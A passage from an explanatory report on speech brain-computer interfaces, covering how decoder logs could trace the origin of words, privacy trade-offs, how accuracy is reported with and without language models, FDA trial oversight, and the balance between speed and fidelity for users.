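If a family or a court later questions a sentence, the final text won't show where its words came from. A useful log would contain the phoneme probabilities, the candidate sentences with their separate neural and language-model scores, any corrections, and the software version. Researchers could then work out which sentence best fitted the neural evidence, as with "Maeve".

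The decoder's phoneme probabilities are small enough to store. T15's decoder produces 41 every 80 ms, or about 510 a second. T15 spoke for roughly 580 hours during the study, so storing them all would take about 4 GB at four bytes each.

Privacy is a harder problem, because such a log would also preserve words that the user rejected or never meant to say. T15's privacy mode saves nothing, which protects him but leaves no evidence if someone disputes a sentence. A user could encrypt the log and decide who can open it, though a court might still order its release.

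Public recordings let outsiders run similar checks on research results. Wairagkar and colleagues have released the neural data from their voice study, and other teams have used T12's and T15's copy-task recordings to test new decoders and language models.

### Reporting results without a language model

Accuracy figures would be more informative if researchers always reported them with and without the language model. He and colleagues complain that teams use word errors, phoneme errors, delays and listeners' judgements inconsistently, which makes their systems hard to compare. They propose a common framework that also covers expressiveness, conversation and performance over time, and they recognise that language models raise the question of "who said what".

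The phrase "without a language model" can mislead. He and colleagues list a 2020 study by Makin's team in which the best participant had a word error rate of about 3% with no separate language model. But the participants read from a fixed set of sentences, and the test used new recordings of sentences the network had already learned. A network can memorise 50 sentences much as a language model learns which words go together. Researchers therefore also need to report vocabulary size and whether the test sentences were new.

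### What the US regulator asks for

Speech implants are still experimental, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees them through clinical trials. Paradromics is testing its implant in an early feasibility study, a small first trial, under an Investigational Device Exemption, which lets a company test an unapproved device in people. The exemption doesn't mean the FDA has found the device effective or its sentences accurate.

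*From Neurons to Conversation* cites the FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain–computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation. The guidance gives companies non-binding recommendations on laboratory tests and clinical trials. It came out two years before the first implants with a 125,000-word vocabulary, so it is unlikely to settle how a company should measure fluent errors or a language model's contribution.

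These questions will matter more when a company applies to sell a speech implant. A regulator could accept an average word error rate as evidence that the device helps people communicate, but that average says little about how often the device drops a "not" or speaks when the user is silent. A trial could count those failures separately and test people's own sentences as well as copied ones.

### Speed and ease, or fidelity?

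People who put speed first can cite what users want. Sankaran and colleagues cite surveys in which most potential users wanted to hold normal conversations and prioritised speed, reliability and ease of use. One group that consulted users of brain–computer interfaces urged developers to explore word and phrase prediction until implants can decode speech at a conversational rate. Even a perfectly faithful system could stop someone from saying what they mean if it took a minute per sentence, because they could be left out of most conversations.

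Maslen and Rainey put more weight on control. Speed is a poor reason to give up control if the user can't practically notice or undo the language model's changes.

Users in the surveys also listed reliability among their priorities, so the surveys don't establish that they would trade fidelity for speed. T15's behaviour suggests that people's preferences depend on the situation. He switched to silent speech, which is faster but less accurate, but he also accepted a correction screen that took three times as long as the first one. Peracha and colleagues note that a mostly correct sentence is often good enough in conversation, while a report or a written message may need to be exact.

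He and colleagues draw a similar distinction between systems for reliable communication at home and systems that restore natural conversation. But the same person may need both within minutes, for example when a chat with a nurse turns into a decision about a feeding tube. Software may not detect that change, but the nurse will notice it and can ask the user to confirm the exact words with the eye tracker before anyone acts on them.
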